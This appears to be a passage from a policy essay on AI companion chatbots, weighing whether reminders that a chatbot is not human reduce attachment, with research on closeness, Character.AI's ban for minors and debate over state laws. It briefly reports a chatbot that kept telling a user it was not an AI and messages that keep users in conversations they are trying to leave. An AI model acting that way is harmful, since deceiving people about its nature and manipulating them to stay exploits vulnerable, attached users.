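Lawmakers in New York and California assume that users will be safer if a chatbot regularly reminds them that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know the chatbots aren't human and become attached anyway. Reminders meant to prevent closeness could even encourage it, since many people confide more readily in a machine and confiding tends to strengthen a bond.

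They also worry that reminding someone who feels isolated that their main source of support isn't a person could hurt them and, in extreme cases, might contribute to suicidal thinking. This risk is a reason to time reminders carefully, but the evidence for it is slight. The State News (2026) reports that Campos-Castillo also considers the evidence for some of the new proposals insufficient.

No published trial appears to have tested reminders that a companion is an AI on people who are attached to one. The nearest evidence comes from Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Its two randomised studies gave 492 people replies that either a person or a language model had written in advance. The AI replies created more closeness than the human ones only when they were labelled as human.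 Knowing from the outset that the replies come from an AI can therefore limit closeness to a stranger, but it may have much less effect once a bond exists.

Some people also forget or disregard what they have been told. In another UC Davis study, every participant knew in advance that a chatbot would text them to encourage exercise, yet some later reported thinking they had been texting a real person. Repeated reminders that they are texting a chatbot might help such people. Reminders might also have helped the man who wrote to Big sis Billie, if the chatbot had not kept contradicting them.

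Reminders are thus a sensible remedy for deception, but they may not reduce dependence. A user who sincerely asks whether anyone is there needs a truthful answer at that moment, not a notice three hours later. A user who knows the companion is an AI but can't stop using it needs something else, such as an easy way to leave or help finding other company. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders, then measuring whether users feel worse and whether they use the companion less.

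### How companies and their defenders respond

Companies have mostly responded with safeguards for young people. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November, after limiting them to two hours a day. The ban went further than the law required. It also ended many existing attachments within weeks, and it could protect only teenagers the company identified as under 18. No published study appears to show whether these teenagers went back to their friends, moved to other chatbots or lied about their age.

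Ambrose (2026) opposes broad restrictions in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are repeating mistakes they made with social media by turning to bans, content restrictions and age verification, and that differing state laws will be hard to comply with. Ambrose instead recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at "documented harms", so that children keep access to useful tools.

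The research partly supports Ambrose. Average effects on wellbeing in the trials were small, and many of the feared harms are still hypotheses. But requiring documented harm favours companies when only they hold the data needed to document it. That standard also doesn't protect every practice, since the goodbye experiments show that certain messages keep people in conversations they are trying to leave. Flourish shows that a companion can do without such messages.

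McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, have helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out many of the chatbots people confide in.
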